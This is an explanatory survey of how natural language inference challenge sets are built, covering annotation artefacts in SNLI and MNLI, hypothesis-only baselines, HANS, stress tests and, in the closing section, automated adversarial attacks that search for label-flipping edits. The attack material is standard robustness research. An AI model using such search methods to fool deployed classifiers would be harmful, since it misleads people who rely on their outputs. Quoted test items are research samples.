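# Adversarial and constraint-generated test sets for natural language inference: how they are built and whether they measure robustness

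## Natural language inference and the reasons for testing beyond accuracy

In natural language inference (NLI), also known by the older name recognising textual entailment, a system receives a premise, which it takes as true, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, or neutral if the premise leaves it open. Some datasets merge contradiction and neutral into "not entailed". Entailment is looser here than in logic. A hypothesis counts as entailed if an ordinary reader of the premise would conclude that it is almost certainly true, and that reader may draw on common knowledge, such as that dogs are animals or that warfarin thins the blood.

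| | Everyday premise: "Two dogs are running through a field." | Biomedical premise: "The patient took warfarin until March, when her doctor switched her to apixaban." |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | The patient has taken a blood thinner. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The patient stayed on warfarin all year. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The patient had a nosebleed in February. |

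The dog sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the data for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The clinical column is an invented example.

Researchers care about this narrow task because many other tasks reduce to it. Checking a summary against an article, or a claim about a drug against a trial report, means asking whether one text supports another. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that NLI is also useful for evaluation because it requires a system to represent what sentences mean but requires little other difficult machinery. A score on it should therefore measure language understanding fairly directly, though whether it does depends on the test data.

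Good models now get close to 90% of the standard test items right. Researchers still build new sets, collectively called challenge sets, with items that target a suspected weakness instead of sampling ordinary data. The first reason for using them is the way the standard data was created.

### SNLI and MNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Bowman and colleagues took most of the premises from the photo captions in Flickr30k and hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each premise therefore has one hypothesis per label, so a system that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time.

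In SNLI, the premise and hypothesis describe the scene in a single photo, so a reader can safely assume that the dog in the hypothesis is the dog in the premise. In earlier datasets, it was often unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same sinking, but otherwise the pair is neutral. Assuming a shared event for every pair also gives absurd results, because a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would then contradict a sentence about somebody's lunch.

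For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test items, four more workers each supplied a label. When at least three of the five people agreed, their choice became the gold label, or official answer. About 98% of these pairs received a gold label, but all five people agreed on only 58%. They disagreed most about the neutral label.

Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI, 433,000 pairs) by the same method, but from more varied text. They drew premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. A total of 387 workers wrote the hypotheses from prompts that varied only slightly by genre. The training data covers five of the genres. The test data covers all ten, divided into a "matched" set from the five training genres and a "mismatched" set from the other five.

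### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models

One way to prepare a model for natural language inference is fine-tuning. Researchers start from an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a network already trained on large amounts of raw text, and train it further on labelled pairs. The encoder turns the premise and hypothesis into a vector z, and an added layer turns z into three scores, r = Wz + c. The softmax function converts these into probabilities, giving label j the value exp(r_j) divided by the sum of exp(r_i) over the three labels. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Learning any pattern that predicts the training labels can lower this loss, even if the pattern is only a phrase that occurs mostly in hypotheses with one label and has no bearing on how the premise relates to the hypothesis.

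Prompting requires no extra training. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave large language models a premise and a hypothesis and asked them to answer in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For the models they ran themselves, they took the answer word with the highest probability as the prediction. Qwen3.8-27B reached 88.9% on MNLI, close to the 87.8% of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Prompted models have their own bias towards one answer, whatever the input. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of MNLI items.

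### What the hypothesis gives away

The builders of both corpora used separate premises for training and test data, so no caption or source sentence appears in both splits. But the splits shared the same instructions, worked examples and pool of writers. If writers fall back on a habit, such as making a caption false by putting "nobody" in front of it, the habit appears in about the same proportion in both splits, and a model that has learned it benefits at test time. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) concludes that scores on a dataset's own test split are therefore too high.

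MNLI's first results are consistent with this. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the day, scored 72.3% on the genres it was trained on (matched) and 72.1% on five new ones (mismatched). On SNLI the same MNLI-trained model scored 60.7%, against 86.7% for an ESIM trained on SNLI. MNLI's new genres changed the premises, but the hypotheses still came from the same group of writers working to near-identical prompts. SNLI had different writers, but its premises were also photo captions, an unusual genre, so the comparison is only suggestive.

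The problem with MNLI lies less in the quirks of individual writers than in habits that hundreds of them share. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT with a tag on each item identifying its writer. On MNLI the tag raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so knowing the writer helps to predict the label. When they tested on writers absent from the training data, accuracy fell by up to 23 points on OpenBookQA, a science question set with 84 writers. On MNLI the changes ranged from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 4.6 across five groups of less prolific writers, and a follow-up experiment with the most prolific ones indicated that most of the variation came from how hard their items were.

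Two groups measured those habits by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Because NLI is a relation between two texts, a classifier given only one of them should do little better than always guessing the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural sentence encoder.

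| Accuracy without the premise (%) | Commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues' MNLI figures are for the development data. Such a classifier is called a hypothesis-only baseline, and the patterns it uses are called annotation artefacts. These are traces of how people made the data that let a model predict the label without the intended reasoning.

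To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of a word's occurrences that fall under label l. Some of the highest values for SNLI:

| Label | Words in the hypothesis and their p(l\|w) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | instrument 0.90, least 0.90, Humans 0.88 |
| Neutral | tall 0.93, competition 0.88, because 0.83 |
| Contradiction | Nobody 1.00, asleep 0.91, sleeping 0.88, cat 0.84 |

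Most of these patterns make sense given the workers' task. Flickr photos usually show people doing things, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any caption. The quickest way to write an entailed sentence is to use a more general word, such as "instrument" for "guitar". A neutral sentence needs a detail that the caption leaves open, such as somebody's height or a reason for what they are doing. Workers probably mentioned cats to contradict the many captions about dogs. Gururangan and colleagues also point to the instructions, whose worked example includes a generalisation ("animals outdoors") and a purpose clause (puppies running "to catch a stick"). Workers seem to have copied both. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the same habits in word pairs. In SNLI, "nobody is" always occurs with the contradiction label,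 while "waiting for" is associated with neutral.

Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, partly because some workers wrote them by deleting words from the premise.

This doesn't prove that models reading both texts use the cues, so Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into those their premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and retested three leading models. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. A large gap like this could appear even if a model gives the cues only modest weight, because the hard items are by construction those where the cues point to the wrong answer. DIIN's score on them is also still far above chance. *Don't Learn, Ground*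 (2025) provides a cleaner test by pairing SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises. RoBERTa's accuracy still differed by 23.3 points between easy and hard hypotheses, and that difference has to come from the hypotheses.

Removing the easy items does not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral items, which is a new artefact. The easy items are also correct, and a model should learn facts such as that a dog is an animal.

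How a dataset is built affects which clues it contains. Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only baseline on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses to order. On several datasets where people only judged existing pairs, the baseline gained nothing. In FN+, which was made by automatically replacing words with paraphrases, bad replacements made hypotheses ungrammatical and also led to the label "not entailed", so grammar became a clue to the label. In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly called entailed were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly called not entailed. Anyone who generates test items by program faces this problem. Artefacts also appear in hypotheses written by experts, such as those that clinicians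 wrote for the medical dataset MedNLI.

A classifier can also score well without the premise because it has learned facts about the world. "The campaign was sentient" is false whatever the premise, and a classifier can label it correctly if it has learned that campaigns are not sentient. This matters most in biomedicine. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering benchmark, and five language models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. Surface cues are an unlikely explanation, because a classifier trained on the questions alone did not beat the majority answer on recent test sets, so the models were probably drawing on medical knowledge.

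Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether artefacts still matter for large language models that never trained on the task. They wrote new items from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its known cues. They then damaged the items and computed the share of above-chance performance that survived, R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c), where s is the score and c is chance. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of that performance on MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on cue-free ones (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes "not" and "never", the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. The models scored 93–98% on intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw the inference without the cues, but MNLI accuracy doesn't show whether a model did so or relied on them. The two sets are small (168 and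 148 items), one volunteer checked most of the items, and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer.

New datasets now often report how well models do without the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set about Southeast Asian culture, gives two 27-billion-parameter models only the hypothesis and finds F1 scores of 21–29%, below the 33.3% it treats as chance. This is some evidence that the hypotheses don't give away the labels, but a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever it has no premise would also score low, because F1 falls when answers are concentrated in one class. Training a classifier on the set's own hypotheses, as was done in 2018, is a stricter test. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds such a classifier from ELECTRA, a pre-trained encoder, using the same softmax layer as an ordinary NLI model but omitting the premise.

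### Three meanings of robustness

People tend to call a model that avoids such shortcuts robust, but the word covers several abilities. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives one definition that covers them. A model f is trained on inputs x with correct labels y from a distribution D, then tested on pairs (x′, y′) from a different distribution D′. Its robust accuracy is the expected share of pairs from D′ for which f(x′) = y′. The kinds of robustness differ in where D′ comes from.

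A label-preserving edit changes an item's wording but not its correct answer (y′ = y), so the model should repeat its answer. A label-changing edit is a small alteration that makes a different answer correct (y′ ≠ y), so the model should change its answer. Out-of-distribution data consists of unedited items from another source, genre or method of making data, and the model should be as accurate on them as on the original data.

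A model can have any one of these without the other two. Three crude rules illustrate this, in an example that omits the neutral label and uses a single clinical item to represent a set of out-of-distribution data. The first rule always answers "entailment". The overlap rule answers "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and "contradiction" otherwise. The negation rule answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "no" or "not", and "entailment" otherwise. The premise in the first three rows is "Two dogs are running through a field."

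| Hypothesis | Correct label | Always "entailment" | Overlap rule | Negation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Two dogs are running." | Entailment | right | right | right |
| Label-preserving edit: "Two dogs are not standing still." | Entailment | right | wrong | wrong |
| Label-changing edit: "Two dogs are sleeping." | Contradiction | wrong | right | wrong |
| Clinical note, "The patient took warfarin but took no aspirin": "The patient took no warfarin." | Contradiction | wrong | wrong | right |

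The rule that always answers "entailment" would pass any test made only of label-preserving edits to entailed items, because its answer never changes. The overlap rule catches the change in the sleeping-dogs example only because it counts every new word against entailment. The negation rule would stay accurate on clinical data as long as the people writing clinical hypotheses had the same habits as SNLI's workers, so steady accuracy on a new source can result from a shared artefact.

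Real models are less crude, but they too may have some of these abilities without the others. Wang and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which robustness to artificial changes gave little or no robustness to natural ones, and they describe the link between the two in language processing as relatively unexplored. They also report that a significant share of edits meant to preserve the label either change it or leave human raters divided, so a model's correct answer can be scored as wrong.

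### Diagnosis and prediction

People build challenge sets for two reasons. The first is to diagnose what a model gets wrong and, if possible, why. A hundred pairs like the sleeping dogs will show whether a model depends on negation words to spot a contradiction, even if no user ever types such a sentence. The second is to predict how a model will do in use, so people treat a low score as a warning that it will fail there. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) cite both reasons in *Dynabench*, where they complain that models with superhuman benchmark scores fail on simple challenge examples and falter in real-world scenarios.

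Failing on a challenge set does not show that a system will make many errors in use. If a pattern appears in a share q of the inputs a system receives in use, and the system gets a share e of those inputs wrong, the pattern causes errors on q × e of all inputs. A system that fails on 80% of cases of a construction found in 0.2% of inputs makes errors on 0.16% of inputs because of it. A system that fails on 10% of cases of a construction found in 30% of inputs makes errors on 3%, nearly twenty times as many, despite a far better challenge-set score. A challenge set can be used to estimate e but not q. Even the estimate of e may not hold in use, because items generated from templates, as in HANS, or written by people trying to fool a particular model, as in ANLI, may not resemble what users write.

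Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more than the average one for a system in a critical role, so they would not accept average frequency as the right measure. A clinic that relies on a model to catch contradictions in patient records has reason to agree. A rare pattern can do serious harm, and a hostile user can make it common. Kiela and colleagues also concede that challenge sets often give unstable results and are too small to separate one model from another. They consider these sets valuable for assessment but insufficient to guarantee that a model has learned what its builders intended. Settling the matter for a given set requires comparing systems' scores on it with records of the same systems' errors in actual use.

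## Items generated from templates and word substitutions

A program can create a test item by editing a sentence, and can label it correctly without anyone reading it, as long as the edit has a predictable effect on meaning. For example, replacing "saxophone" with "musical instrument" in the caption "A man is holding a saxophone" gives a sentence that follows from the original, since every saxophone is a musical instrument. Replacing it with "harp" gives a contradiction, assuming both sentences describe the same moment. These labels depend on the meanings of words, but grammar or logic can also determine a label. Generating thousands of items then takes little more effort than generating one, and all of them test the same suspected weakness, but any flaw in the rule affects every item it produces.

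### Replacing one word

A synonym has the same meaning as another word, and an antonym has the opposite meaning. A hypernym is a more general word ("instrument" for "guitar"), and two words under the same hypernym, such as "guitar" and "saxophone", are co-hyponyms. Programs can look up these relations in WordNet, a hand-built database of English.

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, used such relations to build the test set known as Breaking NLI. They worked in four steps:

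1. They took premises from SNLI's training data that contained a word on one of their lists. The lists came from online resources for learners of English and covered topics such as colours, drinks, rooms and countries. They added antonyms from WordNet.
2. They copied each premise and replaced one word or short noun phrase. Synonyms and hypernyms gave entailments, while antonyms and mutually exclusive co-hyponyms gave contradictions.
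3. They discarded a sentence if the new word formed a two-word sequence with fewer than ten occurrences in Wikipedia. This removes "Michael Syria", which the program would otherwise make out of "Michael Jordan".
4. Three crowd workers answered three yes/no questions about each remaining pair: whether the sentences describe the same event, whether the new one adds information, and whether it is incorrect or ungrammatical. A single "yes" to the last question removed the pair. Different events meant contradiction, the same event with nothing new meant entailment, and the same event with something new meant neutral.

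A majority of human votes therefore decides each final label, with the dictionary relation as a first guess. The set has 8,193 items: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral items. The neutral items are by-products, such as "A couple drinking wine" followed by "A couple drinking champagne". Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model cannot fail merely because a word is new to it.

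These items were easier for people than SNLI's own, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% against 87.7%, but much harder for the models of the day. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6%, and that of the Decomposable Attention model, which aligns words across the two sentences and ignores their order, fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. ESIM got 96% of the colour items right but only 3% of the planet items. Its accuracy was 40% on word pairs that never appeared in SNLI's contradictions and 98.5% on pairs that appeared there at least 100 times. It had evidently learned to distinguish colours from many examples, without learning anything general enough to cover planets.

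KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, reached 83.5%. A program that only looked up the relation between the two words in WordNet reached 85.8%. But contradictions make up 87.4% of the set, so a system that always answers "contradiction" would beat both. Glockner and colleagues warn against using such a lopsided set as a main evaluation. The scores by category are more informative than the total, though the entailed items have a different problem. On synonyms, ESIM scored 99.7% and the WordNet program 70.5%, probably because a model that relies on word overlap labels two sentences as entailment when they share all but one word.

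Models soon did well on the set. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) report that the smaller version of BERT scored 92.2% and the larger one 94.2%, level with the human estimate. They attribute this mostly to pre-training on large amounts of varied text. These scores leave newer models almost no room to improve, but the method is still used, for example in *MERGE* (2025), an NLI test built on minimal replacements of expressions.

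### When the dictionary is right and the label is wrong

A relation between two words does not guarantee the same relation between the sentences that contain them. Breaking NLI labels "The man is holding a saxophone" and "The man is holding an electric guitar" a contradiction, but a man can hold both. Glockner and colleagues justify the label with SNLI's assumption that a caption mentions the most prominent thing in the scene. That assumption is reasonable for photos but dangerous for other text, such as medical notes. A note that a patient takes warfarin does not contradict a note that she takes aspirin, although the two drugs are co-hyponyms.

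Checking every item by hand catches some of these cases, and checking a sample shows how common they are. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, built an antonym test from single sentences in MNLI's development data. An algorithm picked the likely dictionary sense of each noun and adjective, and a program replaced the word with an antonym of that sense from WordNet. This gave 3,295 pairs, all labelled contradiction. Three people read 100 of them, and at least two agreed with the label for 86%. If that sample is typical, a perfect reader would score about 86% on the test.

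The failures they list include metaphors, wrongly guessed word senses, and conversational text, where "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" is changed to end in "no". Substitution can also produce a sentence that is odd but not wrong, such as "The Joint Venture had justified itself by failure", an antonymy example in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020).

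Replacing words can also introduce a new artefact. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) counted general and specific words in Levy/Holt, a set of short NLI pairs. In entailed pairs, the general word tended to be in the hypothesis (92 cases against 65), and in the other pairs it tended to be in the premise. General words are also often more common, so a model could get many hypernym items right by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common word. To rule this out, a test needs items where the hypothesis has the more general word but is not entailed.

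Monotonicity sets provide such items. "The man is holding a guitar" entails "The man is holding an instrument", but "The man is not holding a guitar" does not entail "The man is not holding an instrument", since he may have a trumpet. Logicians call a position in a sentence upward monotone if a more general word there keeps the sentence true, and downward monotone if a more specific one does. Negation reverses the direction, and so do some quantifiers:

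| Sentence frame | From "dogs" to "poodles" | From "poodles" to "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| All … are barking | Entailment | Neutral |
| Some … are barking | Neutral | Entailment |
| No … are barking | Entailment | Neutral |

A program can logically derive the label from the direction of entailment at the substituted position and the relation between the two words. The same pair of words appears under both labels, so knowing that poodles are dogs is not enough to answer correctly. A second negation reverses the direction again, which makes an item harder without using unusual words. However, if the lexicon lists the wrong sense of a word, the label is wrong even though the derivation is valid.

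### Sentence templates: HANS

The labels in the test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) depend almost entirely on sentence structure, whereas those in monotonicity sets also depend on the words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. They found that this shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data and the wrong one for only 261, so training does little to discourage it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

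Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three versions of the shortcut. In the table below, each version is a special case of the one before it. The last two columns give the accuracy of two models on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The first model is the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned on MNLI. The second is GPT-4, which Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) with no examples in the prompt.

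| Shortcut | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis … | Item where it fails | BERT (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 16 | 100 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 4 | 73.5 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 16 | 80 |

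For each of three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailed. They also kept the items for each shortcut separate, so no lexical-overlap item has a hypothesis that appears as an unbroken stretch of its premise. A model that strictly follows a shortcut will fail every item in a known part of the set, which makes the cause much easier to identify than a somewhat lower average would.

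HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because some of its non-entailed pairs could reasonably be labeled either neutral or contradiction. For example, if the premise is "The judge helped the actor," the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could also be true, but a reader would tend to assume it isn't. A model's answer of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

One subsequence template reads "The N₁ P the N₂ V" for the premise and "The N₂ V" for the hypothesis, where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. In a version where the verb takes an object, the slots can hold "manager", "near", "professor" and "recommended the bankers":

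- Premise: The manager near the professor recommended the bankers.
- Hypothesis: The professor recommended the bankers.

The phrase "near the professor" only identifies which manager is meant. The manager did the recommending, and the premise leaves open what the professor did, so the label is non-entailment. This holds for any nouns and verbs in the slots, so nobody needs to label the 1,000 items individually. But the hypothesis repeats the end of the premise word for word, so a model that relies on the subsequence shortcut would predict "entailment".

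In 2019, BERT got 6% of the items from this template right, and the three other models tested got none. BERT predicted entailment for nearly all of these items. It also predicted entailment for every item from a matching template where the phrase comes last and the shortcut gives the right answer ("The authors called the judges near the doctor" entails "The authors called the judges"), so it got all of those right.

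Yuan and colleagues prompted Gemini-Pro to reason step by step about the manager item, but this did not help. The model's output repeated the premise correctly, but the second step was the mistaken claim that the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea" and that the two sentences were syntactically identical. The output then concluded that the premise entails the hypothesis.

McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for a low score. They chose a core vocabulary in which every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb, or as the object of every verb that takes one. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. For items that depend on a particular use of a verb, such as "believed" followed by a whole clause, they chose only verbs that appear in that use at least 50 times in MNLI's training data.

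McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%, which supports the labels. Crowd workers scored only 76%, even after the researchers removed 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. The same population had scored 92% on MNLI in earlier work. Some of the sentences are hard to parse. Most readers have to reread "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", for example, because it lacks a comma after "presented". But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they were not making the models' mistake.

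All four models tested in 2019 scored at least 93% on each group of entailed items and at most 16% on each group of non-entailed ones. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but averaged about 55% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" gives 50%. Its errors were less uniform than the three shortcuts would produce. Given sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labeled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but it always labeled "The lawyer danced" as entailed. It had apparently learned something about the clause right after "if" but not about conditionals as a whole.

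Later scores depend heavily on the model. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned the small BERT on MNLI again and got 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap items, although scores on those items vary a lot between training runs. In *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021), RoBERTa-large, a bigger encoder with more pre-training, reached 78.2%. Chien and Kalita also found that the large BERT scored higher than the small one, but not on every template. Both scored about zero on "or" items, labelling "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" as entailing "The actor helped the lawyers".

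Prompting a large language model instead of fine-tuning an encoder does not by itself remove the problem. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with no examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model correctly labeled 99.7% of the entailed subsequence items but 6% of the non-entailed ones, much like BERT.

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) reports HANS scores of 88.1% for GPT-4o, 86.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with eight solved SNLI examples in the prompt. When the examples also gave a reason for each possible label, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose to 85.4% and GPT-4o's barely changed. These averages don't show which half of the set the errors are in. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are no evidence that HANS is still hard for the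 best systems. A high score from a newer model should also be read with some caution, because the items have been public since 2019 and could be in its training data.

### The stress tests

Naik and colleagues started from model errors, whereas HANS started from a theory about what models might be doing. They collected 100 items from MNLI's matched development data that the best sentence-encoder model of the time had got wrong, and sorted them by apparent cause. High or low word overlap accounted for 29%, negation words for 13%, missing world knowledge for 12% and antonyms for 5%. Numbers, a long premise and bad grammar accounted for 3–4% each. A second sample, from the mismatched data, looked similar. They then wrote rules to generate large numbers of items for six kinds of difficulty. The final column shows the best score among six models on the matched genres, where the best score on unedited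 MNLI items was 74.2%.

| Test | Rule | Labels confirmed in a human check (%) | Best score in 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a noun or adjective with its antonym | 86 | 36.4 |
| Numbers | Change or qualify a quantity | 91 | 31.3 |
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 91 | 58.3 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | not reported | 52.4 |
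| Length | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | 85 | 63.7 |
| Spelling | Swap two letters, or hit a neighbouring key, in one word of the hypothesis | not reported | 68.3 |

The overlap, negation and length tests cover MNLI's whole development set because their rule, adding a tautology to the premise or the hypothesis, works on any item. A tautology T is true in every possible situation, so "p and T" is true exactly when p is. Adding T therefore cannot change the relation between premise and hypothesis, and the item keeps its label.

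The number test needed new premises, because few MNLI items involve quantities. Naik and colleagues took sentences from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra problems, and kept about 2,500 that came from problems with short solutions and contained both a number and a named person, place or organisation. In one of these sentences, Tim has 350 pounds of cement. The program creates an entailed hypothesis by changing the number and adding a suitable qualifier, so that Tim has less than 750 pounds. It creates a contradiction by either changing the number without a qualifier or putting "more than" or "less than" before the original 350. It creates a neutral item by swapping the premise and hypothesis of the entailed pair, since Tim could have less than 750 pounds without having exactly 350. The test has 7,596 items, and human checkers called 98% of a sample trivial. No model scored above the 33% expected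 from guessing.

The models' errors on this test may come from word overlap rather than an inability to compare numbers, because the rules produce hypotheses that repeat nearly every word of the premise. Naik and colleagues examined the errors shared by the best and worst models and found that 78% were neutral or contradictory items marked as entailed, the error that relying on overlap would produce. Most of the rest were entailed items with "more than" or "less than" that the models marked as contradictions, possibly because MNLI's writers often used those phrases to write contradictions. Naik and colleagues take these errors as a sign that the models relied on surface cues instead of reasoning about quantities. The test can't show how the models would compare quantities without those cues.

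The negation test has a similar problem. Naik and colleagues found that adding "and false is not true" made models answer "neutral" too often, apparently because the extra words made the hypothesis less like the premise. It did not produce more false contradictions, as it should have if the models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. The word-overlap test adds a similar phrase without "not", so comparing the two tests separates the effect of the negation from that of the extra words. The model with the best scores on both tests fell from 73.7% to 58.3% on the word-overlap test and to 52.4% on the negation test. About 15 of the 21 points it lost on the negation test therefore came from the extra words rather than the negation.

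Later models do better, but not always by much. In Chien and Kalita's experiments, BERT-large averaged 77.2% across the stress-test categories. Chien and Kalita found that models ranked in much the same order on the stress tests as on MNLI, and called the items more artificial than those in HANS. In Honda and Oka's experiments, GPT-4o scored 78.3% on the stress tests and 91% on SNLI, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.3% and 89.8%.

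Yuan and colleagues found a much larger drop on their own version of the negation test. GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary MNLI items but 54.3% on the negation items. However, they chose endings at random from a set of six, not all of which are tautologies. Adding "and green is not red" should not change the correct answer. But "and history never change" is ungrammatical and not logically true, and a careful reader could answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't settle it. Some of the 31-point drop may come from defensible answers scored as errors.

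### Strange text and failures nobody predicted

A model's error on a sentence that no one would write is hard to interpret, even if the label is correct. Human checkers coped with the added phrase "and true is true", and their agreement with the labels was close to the usual level for MNLI. But people expect what they read to be relevant, so they have to decide to ignore a pointless addition, and a model trained on normal prose has had little practice at that. A drop in accuracy on such items could come from a shortcut, from unfamiliar text or from both. Comparing two kinds of padding, as above, helps to tell these causes apart. HANS avoids this kind of nonsense, but it consists of short sentences about people such as lawyers, actors and senators, and a user is unlikely to type one like "The senators paid in the office danced". This makes HANS less useful for predicting errors in use, but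 not for diagnosing shortcuts.

The size of a generated set can also be misleading. The 1,000 items from one HANS template use different nouns and verbs but share a single grammatical pattern, so they measure a model's accuracy on that pattern very precisely but provide little evidence about other patterns. As a test of whether a model understands sentence structure, HANS is closer to 30 observations than to 30,000, and McCoy and colleagues chose all 30 patterns in advance.

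Naik and colleagues started from a model's real mistakes, which makes the choice of what to test less arbitrary but leaves large gaps. They built no test for missing world knowledge because they saw no easy way to generate such items without human writers. They also left out the 6% of errors where the correct answer was unclear even to people. They could find no cause for another 26%, so they could not write a rule to generate similar items.

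## Automated attacks that search for a model's errors

An automated attack builds a test for one particular model, called the target model, whereas HANS and the stress tests are the same for every model. The attack starts from an item that the target model labels correctly and tries edits until the model's answer changes. The edits should preserve the item's meaning, so that the original label still applies and the new answer counts as an error.

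### The search problem

Suppose the target model F gives an item x its correct label y. The attack looks for an edited item x′ that meets two conditions:

- F(x′) ≠ y, so the model no longer gives the correct label.
- C₁(x, x′) = … = Cₙ(x, x′) = 1, where each C is a test that returns 1 if the edit stays within some limit and 0 if it does not.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives this definition and sorts the limits into four kinds. The edited text should mean the same as the original, contain no new grammatical errors, share most of its characters with the original, and not look altered to a reader. Some attacks also cap the number of words changed. In NLI, x is a pair of texts, and attacks usually edit only one, most often the hypothesis.

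*TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library for running attacks, divides every attack into four parts:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded | Any label except the correct one |
| Constraints | Reject edits that go too far | The new word must be the same part of speech |
| Transformation | Proposes edits | Swap a word for a synonym |
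| Search method | Chooses which proposals to try, and in what order | Start with the words that most affect the model's confidence |

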